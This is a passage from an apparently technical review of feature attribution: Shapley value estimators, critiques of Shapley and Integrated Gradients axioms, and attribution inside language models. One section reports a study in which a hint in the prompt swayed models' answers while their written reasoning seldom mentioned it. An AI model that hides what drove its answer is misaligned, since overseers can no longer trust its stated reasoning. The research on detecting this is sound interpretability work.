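where C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size. With ten features, a set of one counts 70 times as much as a set of five. If the regression includes all 2ⁿ sets, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values, so software can estimate them from a sample of sets. When v has no interactions between features, the estimate is exact as soon as the sample has enough different sets to determine the coefficients, as *Shapley Values* (2025) shows.

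Estimators improve if they evaluate each sampled set together with its complement, the set of all the other features. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* that pairing helps because any part of v that is the same for a set and its complement has no effect on the Shapley values, and pairing lets the regression separate that part out. Their method, OddSHAP, fits decision trees to the sampled values to find important interactions. It then adds those with an odd number of features to the regression, because those with an even number cancel out.

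They compared estimators using about 100 evaluations per feature. The table shows the mean squared error for a text classifier, an image classifier and two tree models for tabular data. Only figures in the same column are comparable, because the models' outputs have different scales.

| Estimator | Text, 14 words | Image, 16 patches | Health data, 79 features | Crime data, 101 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
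| Permutation sampling | 0.00062 | 0.00012 | 0.0035 | 2.7 |
| LeverageSHAP | 0.000077 | 0.000035 | 0.00062 | 0.75 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.000031 | 0.000010 | 0.00024 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000046 | 0.000013 | 0.000058 | 0.13 |

LeverageSHAP is KernelSHAP with a better way of choosing sets. RegressionMSR fits a tree model to v and then corrects for the model's errors. According to *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), the tree-based version is about as good as older estimators on small samples and often the best on larger ones. OddSHAP was clearly more accurate than RegressionMSR on the two tabular tasks but slightly less accurate on the two deep networks.

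An error of 0.000013 means a typical error of about 0.004 per image patch, which is small enough for most purposes. But there were only 16 patches, and at 100 evaluations per feature, a heat map of 10,000 separate pixels would take a million evaluations. For larger numbers of features n, *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) calculates how many evaluations are enough for ordinary sampling error to dominate the rest of the error. This number grows in proportion to n log⁴ n for KernelSHAP and n log² n for LeverageSHAP, which is slightly faster than n itself.

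DeepSHAP avoids most of this work by applying Shapley values layer by layer in a backward pass, much as DeepLIFT does with its own rules. Like DeepLIFT, it is not implementation invariant. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with the function x₁x₂x₃, where all inputs are 1 and all baselines are 0. If a network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, DeepSHAP gives half the credit to x₃ and a quarter each to x₁ and x₂. If the network computes x₁(x₂x₃), x₁ gets half and the other two get a quarter each. For the function as a whole, each input's Shapley value is ⅓.

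### The objection to additivity

Shapley's proof relies on additivity, because a rule that divides the total equally among all features with any effect satisfies the other axioms. Kumar and colleagues object that adding two games has no clear meaning for an explanation, and they quote a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two".

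In a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, as most people would expect. But if a model multiplies d independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, f(x)/d, even when their values differ greatly. For example, if two features have values 10 and 0.1, their product is 1 and each gets 0.5, although one is a hundred times larger than the other.

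A good reply to the general objection is that a random forest's prediction is the average of its trees' predictions, so people reasonably expect its credits to be the averages of the trees' credits. The product example is harder to dismiss, but it isn't specific to Shapley values, since IG with a zero baseline also gives each factor an equal share. An equal split is defensible when removing either factor makes the product zero.

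### Decisive features that score zero

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) made a more damaging criticism in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some smallest possible set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, and they found classifiers in which irrelevant features have larger Shapley values than relevant ones. *Explainability is Not a Game* (2024) gives the example of a model that predicts how many extracurricular activities a college's students do. The model predicts exactly one activity for every honors student, regardless of where they come from or what they study. But for an honors student from a city who studies science, honors status has a Shapley value of 0, while the urban home has 0.08 and the field of study −0.5.

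A smaller example from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, shows how this happens. A model has two features that are each 0 or 1:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1, including at (1, 1). If all four input pairs are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. Fixing x₁ = 1 first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, and fixing x₂ = 1 then adds nothing. Fixing x₂ = 1 first raises the expected output to 1.25, and fixing x₁ = 1 then lowers it to 1. Averaging each input's effects over the two orders gives x₁ a credit of 0 and x₂ a credit of 0.25.

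*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings occur for yes/no functions with any number of variables, and Létoffé and colleagues describe examples with continuous models. The features in all these examples are independent or uniformly distributed, so switching between conditional and independent draws doesn't correct the rankings. Using a baseline of (0, 0) doesn't correct the ranking in the small example either, because it gives x₁ 0.5 and x₂ 1.

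One reply is that Shapley values measure how far a feature moves a prediction from an average, not whether it guarantees the prediction. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) again cites features that decide a prediction but score zero. This doesn't refute the reply, since x₂ = 1 does raise the average output in the small example, but it does show that the common reading of a zero score as no influence is wrong. A user can guard against that misreading by also changing each feature alone and looking at the output.

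It is less clear how often this misleads users of real models. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested SHAP and LIME on house-price and wine-quality data. LIME fits a simple linear model to a model's outputs near one input. On average, 26–33% of the features that the two methods ranked as irrelevant still influenced predictions or explanations beyond a set tolerance. According to the paper, this doesn't prove the rankings wrong, because the lowest-ranked feature in a model may still matter.

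Létoffé and colleagues attribute the problem to the choice of v rather than to Shapley's formula. Their corrected score sets v(S) = 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. A feature then scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant, so in the small example x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) proposes other scores that respect relevance. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper on database queries, suggests that its variants of the Shapley value could do the same.

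The correction has drawbacks. The new credits are never negative, so they can't represent evidence against a prediction, and they always add up to 1, so they don't measure how much a feature changed the score. They are also not linear across models. Proving a guarantee can be very slow for a complex model, so the software, nuSHAP, may only check a sample of inputs for counterexamples. If that sample is the training data, any feature value unique to the input being explained counts as a guarantee by itself.

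Létoffé and colleagues compared the five top-ranked features from SHAP and nuSHAP on eleven datasets, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1. Average overlap was below 0.5 on eight datasets and 0.00 on handwritten digits, but it was 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers, so their conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" is too strong. Low overlap also doesn't show which ranking is better, because the two tools compute different quantities.

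## Whether the axioms single out one method

Shapley's theorem shows that only one way of dividing a payoff satisfies its axioms. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues made a similar claim for Integrated Gradients (IG). They stated that path methods, which add up gradients along a path from baseline to input, are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, Sensitivity(b), linearity and completeness. They also stated that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Both statements are false as written. The correct versions need further axioms, which are easier to dispute.

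### From telephone bills to networks

The mathematics comes from economics, where Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley extended the Shapley value in 1974 to games with infinitely many players, each too small to matter alone. *Potential, consistency, and cost allocation prices* (2004) recounts that Billera, Heath and Raanan turned this value into a pricing rule. They applied it to internal telephone bills in 1978.

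In a cost-sharing problem, F(x) is the cost of meeting the demands x₁, …, xₙ of n people, and each person pays a share. Zero demand costs nothing, and more demand never lowers the cost, so no share should be negative. Friedman (2004) proved in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* that any method that satisfies completeness, linearity and Sensitivity(b) on such problems is a weighted average of path methods. Along each path, no demand decreases between zero and its final value. IG uses one such path, and the Shapley value averages over n! of them.

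The 2017 paper gave no separate proof for networks. It remarked that attribution is mathematically the same as cost sharing with the baseline fixed at zero. Sundararajan had been more careful in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011). Sun and Sundararajan pointed out that in attribution the function may fall as well as rise, so negative credits can make sense. They wrote only that they "suspect" a version of Friedman's theorem also holds there.

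### Routes that turn back

In 2022 Lundstrom and colleagues set out how the two problems differ:

| | Cost sharing | Attribution in networks |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Never falls as an input grows | Can rise or fall |
| Gradient | Continuous | Can jump, as with a ReLU |
| Baseline | Zero | Any input |
| Output at the baseline | 0 | Any value |
| Credits | Never negative | Any sign |

Once credits can be negative, the four axioms no longer exclude routes that turn back. In the toy question classifier, which scores 0.9 if a question has both "how" and "many", a method could add "how", add "many", remove "how", remove "many", and then add "how" and "many" again. "Many" gets 0.9 each time it is added, and "how" gets −0.9 when it is removed, so the total credits are −0.9 for "how" and 1.8 for "many".

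These credits add up to 0.9, and the method is linear and implementation invariant and gives unused features no credit. But adding a word never lowers this network's score, so no average of routes without reversals could give "how" a negative credit. The method therefore satisfies all four axioms but is outside the class Friedman described. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether every method that satisfies the axioms is at least an average of path methods with reversals allowed.

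Their repair is an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. If the output never falls as features move from their baseline values toward their input values, no feature may get negative credit. With this axiom added, Friedman's theorem carries over to networks. For a smooth network, the proof goes roughly as follows:

1. The gradients are bounded, so adding a steep enough linear function to F gives a function that never falls.
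2. Friedman's theorem applies to this new function, after a change of coordinates that moves the baseline to zero.
3. Completeness and Sensitivity(b) fix the credits for the linear function, and linearity allows one to subtract them again.

The result extends to networks with ReLUs and max functions, as long as the paths don't run along the surfaces where the gradient is undefined. Two other uniqueness claims from 2020, one by Sundararajan and Najmi and one by Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, had the same gap, and assuming non-decreasing positivity closes it in both.

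### The symmetry proof

The second step of the 2017 argument was supposed to pick the straight line out of all possible routes from the baseline to the input. The function F = x₁x₂ is symmetric in its two inputs. For a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the credit for x₁ is ∫x₂ dx₁, the area under the route, and the credit for x₂ is the area above it. If the route is the curve x₂ = x₁², then x₁ gets ⅓ and x₂ gets ⅔, which violates symmetry. The straight line gives each input ½.

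A path that crosses the diagonal could still enclose equal areas on each side. The proof is therefore restricted to one stretch between crossings, where one feature stays larger than the other, and uses a function that behaves like a product on that stretch and is constant before and after it. The larger feature gets less credit because it increases while the other is still small. So for this input and baseline, the path must be the diagonal.

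The flaw is that the proof covers only this case. Symmetry preservation applies to two features only if they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, built a method that follows the straight line whenever that condition holds and a curve otherwise. They say that their curve never turns back, which is wrong when one feature changes much less than the other, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give one that never does:

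γᵢ(t) = xᵢ′ + (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × t^((xᵢ − xᵢ′)²)

One path from a baseline of zero to the input (1, 0.5) sets x₁ = t and x₂ = 0.5t^0.25, so x₂ increases mostly near the start. For F = x₁x₂, this path credits x₁ with 0.4 and x₂ with 0.1, whereas IG credits each with 0.25. Both results satisfy symmetry preservation because the two inputs have different values.

Strengthening the symmetry axiom does little to single out one method. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn tried requiring that when two interchangeable features swap values in both the input and the baseline, they also swap credits. A method can meet this requirement even if it follows the straight line for every input-baseline pair except one and its mirror image.

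Lerma and Lucas called their own example artificial and saw no reason to abandon the straight line for it. Their paper refutes the proof that IG is unique, but IG still satisfies symmetry. But *Guided Integrated Gradients* also uses symmetry to defend a curved path that people use in practice. It argues that this path, which depends on the network's gradients, preserves symmetry because interchangeable features get equal credit if their values stay equal all along it.

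Lerma and Lucas also corrected the 2017 completeness theorem, which requires only that the function be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Cantor's staircase is a counterexample. It rises continuously from 0 to 1, but its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so IG would attribute none of the rise to its input. They added the condition that the output never changes by more than some fixed multiple of the change in the input, which rules out the staircase. They also required the function to be differentiable almost everywhere along the route itself.

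### Four theorems that hold

In their 2025 paper, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn gave four sets of assumptions, each of which only IG satisfies:

| Assumption | Symmetry (Theorems 7 and 8) | Proportionality (Theorem 9) | Monotonicity (Theorem 11) | Monomials (Theorem 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Completeness | yes | yes | yes | |
| Sensitivity(b) | yes | | yes | |
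| Non-decreasing positivity | yes | yes | yes | |
| A single path | yes | | | |
| Symmetry preservation | yes | | | |
| Affine scale invariance | yes | yes | | |
| Proportionality | | yes | | |
| Symmetric monotonicity | | | yes | |
| Rule for monomials | | | | yes |
| Continuity for Taylor approximations | | | | yes |

Affine scale invariance means a feature's credit doesn't depend on its units or on where its scale starts. Suppose a model's score rises by 0.02 per degree Fahrenheit, the baseline is 50°F and the input is 86°F. Temperature gets a credit of 36 × 0.02 = 0.72. In Celsius, the temperature rises from 10 to 30 degrees and the slope is 0.036 per degree, so the credit is still 20 × 0.036 = 0.72.

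This axiom fills the gap in the symmetry proof. If every feature differs between the input and the baseline, one can choose units in which every feature is 0 in the baseline and 1 in the input. Because all features then have equal values, symmetry requires the route to follow the diagonal, and it stays straight when converted back to the original units. The curved route above violates the axiom because its exponent depends on the size of the change, which is different in Fahrenheit and Celsius.

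Sun and Sundararajan find the axiom especially compelling when the features measure different kinds of things, such as a price and a number of clicks. It is less compelling for photographs, where all pixels share a scale. Blur IG's route averages neighbouring pixels, so it changes if someone rescales one pixel alone. The axiom excludes such routes because of this change, which people working with images have little reason to care about.

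When the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, proportionality requires each feature's credit to be proportional to its value. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) at (1, 2), the output is 1 and IG gives the features ⅓ and ⅔. The Shapley value gives each ½, because neither input alone raises the sum above 2. Proportional shares make sense if the inputs are dollars in a common fund. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that the axiom looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models.

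Symmetric monotonicity applies when the slope of F with respect to one feature is never greater than the slope of G with respect to another, anywhere between baseline and input. The first feature must then get no more credit per unit of change in F than the second gets in G. If the slopes are always equal, the credit per unit must be equal too. For example, the slope of x₁³/3 with respect to x₁ is x₁², and so is the slope of x₁²x₂ with respect to x₂. From (0, 0) to (1, 1), completeness and Sensitivity(b) give x₁ a credit of ⅓ in the first function, so x₂ must get ⅓ in the second. IG gives x₂ this credit, but the Shapley value gives it ½ and so violates the axiom.

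The proof repeats this step to fix the credits for every product of powers, then approximates other functions by polynomials. It doesn't require non-decreasing positivity for smooth functions, but for networks with ReLUs it requires either that axiom or a version of symmetric monotonicity that also covers functions with creases.

### A hundred factors against one

The fourth theorem starts from monomials, which are products of powers, and simply prescribes their credits. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn motivate the rule with x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, which rises from 0 at (0, 0) to 2¹⁰¹ at (2, 2). On the straight line both inputs equal 2a, where a runs from 0 to 1. The gradients are

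- for x₁: 100 × (2a)⁹⁹ × 2a = 100 × (2a)¹⁰⁰
- for x₂: (2a)¹⁰⁰

The gradient for x₁ is 100 times the gradient for x₂ at every point, and both inputs change by 2. IG therefore gives x₁ 100/101 of the output and x₂ 1/101. The Shapley value gives each input half.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive, given the structure of the function, and the 100-to-1 split equitable. But for a zero baseline, IG divides the credit for a monomial in proportion to the exponents, regardless of the input values. At (1, 1000), x₁¹⁰⁰ equals 1 and the output is 1,000, yet x₁ still gets 99% of the credit. Splitting by exponent and splitting equally are both defensible conventions.

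The theorem extends from monomials to other functions by requiring that the credits for a function's Taylor polynomials approach the credits for the function as the polynomials get more accurate. It also needs linearity, because a polynomial is a weighted sum of monomials. The theorem's wording omits linearity, although the paper's summary of its results includes it. The theorem covers only very smooth functions, so it doesn't apply directly to ReLU networks.

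### What uniqueness is worth

Each theorem excludes the Shapley value through one or two assumptions that someone who prefers it has no reason to accept. In the symmetry theorem, the only such assumption is that the method uses a single path, since the Shapley value satisfies everything else in that column. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn want a single path because it takes the least computation. That is a good reason to use IG, but it is unrelated to whether IG's credits are more accurate.

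Sun and Sundararajan raised a more general problem in 2011. Under a typical uniqueness theorem, only one method satisfies the axioms on every function, but several methods may satisfy them on the particular function someone wants to explain. This matters less to anyone who wants a single rule for many networks.

IG and baseline Shapley values agree for sums of one-feature functions and plain products. Sun and Sundararajan proved that for every other function the two differ on at least one pair of input and baseline. One of their examples of a plain product is a firm's spending on a foreign good, which is the amount bought times the price times the exchange rate. If the amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, spending rises by 86. Both methods attribute about 8.6 of this to the amount, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate.

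None of the four theorems helps choose a baseline, because they all take it as given. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* proves only that, for any given smooth path, its axioms force the usual path formula. It concludes that the remaining question is which path to use.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that there is a single best attribution method. Economists have proved that no cost-sharing method has every desirable property, and the same may be true of attribution. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn suggest reading the less common axioms as descriptions of the situations in which IG is preferable. That seems right, and it makes the theorems more useful than treating them as proof that IG is the best method would. The axioms suit inputs that are quantities in different units much better than inputs that are words, which are either present or absent.

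### Is completeness worth having?

The theorems also rest on completeness, or on a rule that implies it, and not everyone wants attributions to satisfy it. The dispute came up in the comments on *Interpretability*, a May 2024 post on the forum LessWrong by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Apollo defended IG there as "a decent attribution method" for measuring how strongly the activations in one hidden layer affect those in a later one.

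The post adds a fifth axiom to the four from 2017. The axes of a hidden layer are often arbitrary, so one can rotate them until a single axis points along the activation vector. With a baseline of zero, the activations (3, 4) become (5, 0), and the first component should get all the credit because the second is inactive. Apollo Research's proof sketch uses a function that shrinks rapidly away from the straight line, so any path that leaves the line gives credit to an inactive direction.

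The axiom has this effect only if the route stays the same when the axes rotate. If a method instead chose a new route without reversals in the new axes, the straight line would be its only option, and it would satisfy the axiom automatically. The sketch also relies on the 2017 version of Friedman's theorem, which Lundstrom and colleagues had refuted two years earlier. Adding non-decreasing positivity would repair that step.

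One commenter was sceptical of IG as a whole. They saw no reason to care about gradients at the baseline, didn't think anyone needed completeness, and doubted that any sensible method could achieve it. Someone replied that credits without some bound hardly count as attributions, but was not especially confident about this.

The toy classifier supports the commenter's point. Deleting "how" lowers the score by 0.9, but IG and the Shapley value, which both satisfy completeness, credit the word with 0.36 and 0.45, so neither predicts the drop.

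But deletion effects can also fail to credit any word. In the network 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), either word is enough for a score of 1. When both are present, deleting one changes nothing, so both effects are 0. IG gives each word ½. Completeness guarantees at least one nonzero attribution whenever the score differs from the baseline score.

IG is slower than deletion for measuring a single connection, but faster for measuring every connection between two large layers. If each layer has 1,000 features, deletion takes about a million forward passes, while IG with 50 steps takes about 50,000 forward and backward passes.

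Apollo Research also gave up completeness when it combined credits over a whole dataset. It squared the credits for each connection, averaged them and took the square root, so that positive and negative credits couldn't cancel. The results no longer add up to the output, but they don't have to if the aim is only to find the strongest connections.

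## Attribution in language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. To write an answer, software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A 200-token answer therefore requires 200 predictions, each with its own attribution.

### Which output, and at what cost

Sarpong and Commey point out that someone explaining generated text can attribute the score of one token, the probability of the whole sequence or a measure such as the answer's correctness. The log-probability of the whole answer is often the most convenient because it is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so by linearity its attributions are the sums of the tokens' attributions. The difference between two tokens' logits is a better choice for explaining why a model wrote "Paris" rather than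 "Rome". Correctness is either 0 or 1, so it has no useful gradient.

With 50 steps, Integrated Gradients (IG) needs 10,000 forward and backward passes to explain 200 tokens separately, but only 50 to explain their sum. A backward pass takes about twice the computation of a forward pass, so even those 50 take as much computation as about 150 forward passes. Sarpong and Commey call this prohibitive for a model with a trillion parameters. It is for routine use, but probably not for investigating one serious failure.

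IG's path also passes through blends of embeddings that no text can produce. Deleting words or sentences avoids this, although the remaining text may be ungrammatical. Deleting the sentences of an 80-sentence prompt one at a time takes 80 forward passes, and each pass shows how one deletion affects every token of a fixed answer.

Companies often don't release their models' weights, so outsiders can't compute gradients and may explain an open model instead. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared the effects of deleting text across models on yes/no questions. The median agreement score was 0.451 for sentences and 0.168 for single words. Two closely related 70-billion-parameter Llama models reached 0.826 for sentences, so substituting an open model is risky unless the two models are closely related.

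### When the model's own text is part of the input

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and those steps become part of the input used to generate the answer. Suppose a prompt includes the hint "I think it's B", the model writes an argument for B, and then it answers B. An attribution for the final token may give nearly all the credit to the argument, even if the model would have argued for C without the hint. Gradients can't trace the hint's influence through the written argument, because picking each token is a discrete choice that can't be differentiated.

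In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) studied such a hint by holding the response fixed. They gave two models descriptions of ethical conflicts, with and without a suggestion that the author was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma-4-E4B-it and from 72.3% to 62.5% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The researchers found explicit mentions of the suggestion in only 4 of 500 Gemma responses and 113 of 500 DeepSeek responses.

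One study compared a model's next-token probabilities at every position of each response under two prompts. It then trained a small network to edit the activations halfway through the model, with one edit per token, so that the probabilities under one prompt moved toward those under the other. Integrated gradients (IG) divided the improvement among the edits, using a path from no edits to full edits.

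To check the credits, they removed the five edits with the largest credits and five random edits from each response, one at a time. The median rank correlation between an edit's credit and the effect of removing it was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek. Ranking the edits by size alone gave 0.36 and 0.53, so IG added some information, but less than the first two correlations suggest. For DeepSeek, the edits closed only 47.8% of the gap between the two prompts.

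The question and tokens with no meaning of their own often received high credit. In Gemma's texts, 29.5% of the four-space indents were among the top 5% of tokens by credit. Swapping activations in the original models confirmed that these positions carried a substantial part of the suggestion's influence. A heat map that highlights blank space can therefore be correct, but a reader can learn very little from it about what information the model stored there.

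### Credit inside the network

To find out what a position stores, researchers attribute outputs to activations inside the network. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan extended IG to hidden units in *How important is a neuron* (2019). The conductance of a hidden unit y is the part of IG's credit that flows through it:

Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) × (∂y/∂xᵢ) da

The formula takes both derivatives at the point x′ + a(x − x′). The first measures how the output responds to the unit, and the second how the unit responds to input i. If all information passes through a layer, the conductances of its units add up to F(x) − F(x′).

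Network B from the DeepLIFT example, ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)), has two hidden units inside the outer ReLU. On the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), the outer ReLU is on only for the second half. During that half, the first hidden unit grows at a rate of 3 and the second at 1. Their conductances are 3 × ½ = 1.5 and −1 × ½ = −0.5, which add up to the output of 1.

Researchers often want to know how replacing one activation would change a model's output. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, such as "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and the same sentence about Brazil. They then copy one component's activation from the Brazil run into the Turkey run and measure how far the score for "Turkish" falls. This takes a separate forward pass for every component.

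Attribution patching estimates all these effects from one backward pass. If h is the activation in the first run and h′ its replacement, the estimated fall in the score is

(h − h′) × ∂F/∂h

with the gradient taken in the first run. This is gradient × input with h′ as the baseline, and it fails in the same way when the output is flat. Averaging the gradient between h′ and h, as IG does, corrects this.

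In 2024, Hanna and colleagues applied this averaging to the connections between components in EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). EAP-IG multiplies the change in the sending component's output by the average gradient at the receiving component's input. It averages the gradient over blends of the two prompts' embeddings, so all connections share the same few backward passes.

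A hidden activation may not move in a straight line even when the prompt does, so this shortcut doesn't satisfy completeness. In network B, the first hidden unit rises by 2 in total and its average gradient is ½, so their product is 1 instead of the conductance of 1.5. The second unit still gets −0.5, so the attributions sum to 0.5 instead of 1.

Averaged gradients can nevertheless rank components well. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) kept only the top-ranked components, replaced the rest with their values from the other prompt, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer remained. They averaged this over different numbers of kept components. A random ranking scores about 0.25, and scores can exceed 1 because some of the replaced components may have reduced the preference for the right answer. The strong methods included patching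 each component separately and a version of IG that takes the gradient at random points on the path. Some other gradient-based methods did poorly. The methods' rankings differed mainly in where they placed the model's MLP blocks, which process each position separately, rather than its attention heads.

Their own method learns the ranking by gradient descent. Each training step picks a random number k, mostly preserves the k components with the highest scores, and adjusts the scores to keep the original answer. After one step of the simplest version, the expected scores match those of a form of IG, apart from a constant. Further training improves the scores. The method scored 5.6 on the public benchmark's hidden test, against 1.95 for the runner-up. However, it ranks components for a whole task and does not explain individual answers.

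### Features from sparse autoencoders

One hidden unit often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its credit hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) addresses this by rewriting the activation vector h as a sum of a few directions out of thousands:

h = Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ + error

Here feature j has direction dⱼ and activation zⱼ. By the chain rule, its estimated effect on the output is zⱼ × (dⱼ · ∂F/∂h). If zⱼ is 4 and the output rises by 0.05 per unit of movement along dⱼ, removing the feature should lower the output by about 0.2. The error is whatever the SAE failed to reproduce, and part of the output can be attributed to it too.

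Many researchers instead choose features by how closely their activity tracks a behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example from Gemma-2-9B, which assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a statistical method ranked first barely changed this probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering it. The gradient estimate closely predicted both results. Guo et al. picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but the pattern held across four pairs of models and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Gradients correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 91–97% of the removals that had one.

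Probes did much worse, at 17–35%. A probe is a separate model trained to predict something from activations, here the score of the answer. Some of the misses probably involve features that were inactive at the last token. The probe used only that position, so it predicted no change for those features.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (October 2026) reached a more pessimistic result in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 32,768 features in its seventh layer. They trained a linear probe and a small neural network on sentences from movie reviews to predict from the SAE features whether a review was positive. They computed attributions for 116 features that were active in at least 5% of sentences and had non-zero weight in the linear probe.

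To measure each feature's real effect, they increased its activity at the last token and recorded the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table shows the rank correlations between average attributions and these effects. An asterisk marks those that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Probe | Method | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
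|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, IG and gradient × input (identical) | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Small network | SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Small network | IG | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Small network | Gradient × input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

The attributions were thus modestly informative about which features matter but did not reliably show the direction of their effects. On the small network, the three methods agreed with one another much better, at 0.42 to 0.80, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that they describe the model accurately.

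The experimental design understates how well attribution predicts the direction of a feature's effect. With the linear probe, a feature's average attribution is its weight times the difference between its mean activity in 2,000 test sentences and in 100 reference sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the sign of that difference is nearly random, which would explain why the weight alone predicts direction better. However, attributions for individual sentences did little better than the averages. Among active features, their average correlation with the direction of the effect was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the small network.

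The attributions also explain the probes, while the interventions act on GPT-2, which may use the same features differently. Guo and colleagues took their gradients from the language model's own output and had a high success rate, which suggests that this mismatch matters a great deal. For debugging a language model, it is therefore better to attribute its own output than a probe's.

### Attribution graphs

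An attribution graph shows how features in earlier layers contribute to later features and finally to an output. Ameisen and colleagues developed the current method for language models in 2025. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input, so they can stand in for the layers that transform each token's activations. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, adapted the method to FLUX.1, a transformer that generates images from text prompts. Their procedure for explaining one feature, such as one for cat eyes, goes as follows:

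1. Run the model once and record the active features, the attention weights and the scaling factors of the normalisation layers. Hold the weights and factors fixed, and replace the layers with transcoders plus their recorded errors.
2. Run one backward pass from the target feature. An earlier feature's credit is its activity times the gradient along its direction.
3. Repeat this for the most influential sources, up to 1,000 backward passes, which takes about 40 minutes on one high-end graphics processor.
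4. Merge copies of the same feature at different positions, then remove weak nodes and connections.

Everything between the active features is now linear, so the credits add up exactly to the target's input, apart from a constant. The gradient is the same everywhere, so the choice of integration path no longer matters. However, the graph holds the attention weights fixed, as conservative propagation does.

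A typical graph for an image feature started with about 10,000 nodes. Merging left 900 to 1,000, and pruning reduced that number by a factor of about 2.4. The graph still had tens of thousands of connections, far too many to check by eye. Mazur and colleagues inspected 50 to 100 nodes in each of about 150 graphs to form hypotheses, which they tested by changing features during generation. In one test, they tried to correct the model's tendency to give an object its usual colour. Changing features chosen from the graph succeeded more often than changing the target feature alone, and it destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen because they were active together.

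In language models, the connections in attribution graphs are less reliable for longer conversations, where users may need them most. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) compared the 40 strongest connections in each graph with measured interventions on 300 conversations of two, four or six turns. Agreement was substantial but fell as conversations got longer, probably because long texts accumulate indirect effects that a linear estimate leaves out. Length may matter more than model size. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) tested a related linear decomposition in models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 between components' scores and the damage from cutting their connections.

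### Language models trained to be attributable

Another option is to build the model so that its attributions are right. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) require that an attribution predict how much an intervention changes the output, and that training prepare the model for the state the intervention creates. Their main model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters. Just before the output layer, it rebuilds each activation from more than 33,000 named concepts, about three times as many unnamed ones, and a remainder.

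The output layer is linear, so a token's logit is exactly the sum of the contributions of the concepts and the remainder. If a concept contributes 0.8 to the logit of "goal", removing that contribution lowers the logit by 0.8. Attributions therefore match the effects of edits exactly by construction, but only for edits at this last stage. The sum doesn't explain why the model activated the concept. Before instruction tuning, concepts accounted for about 88% of the total size of the contributions. This figure includes unnamed concepts, whose contributions are exact but can't be interpreted.

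Changing what the model writes is harder than changing one logit. Madsen and colleagues changed the text by adding a concept's direction in earlier layers, where the exact sum no longer applies. After the initial training, roughly a third of concepts never became active in response, however strong the addition. Extra training on such edits raised the average score for how clearly the text expressed the intended concept from 1.07 to 1.25, on a scale from 0 to 2.

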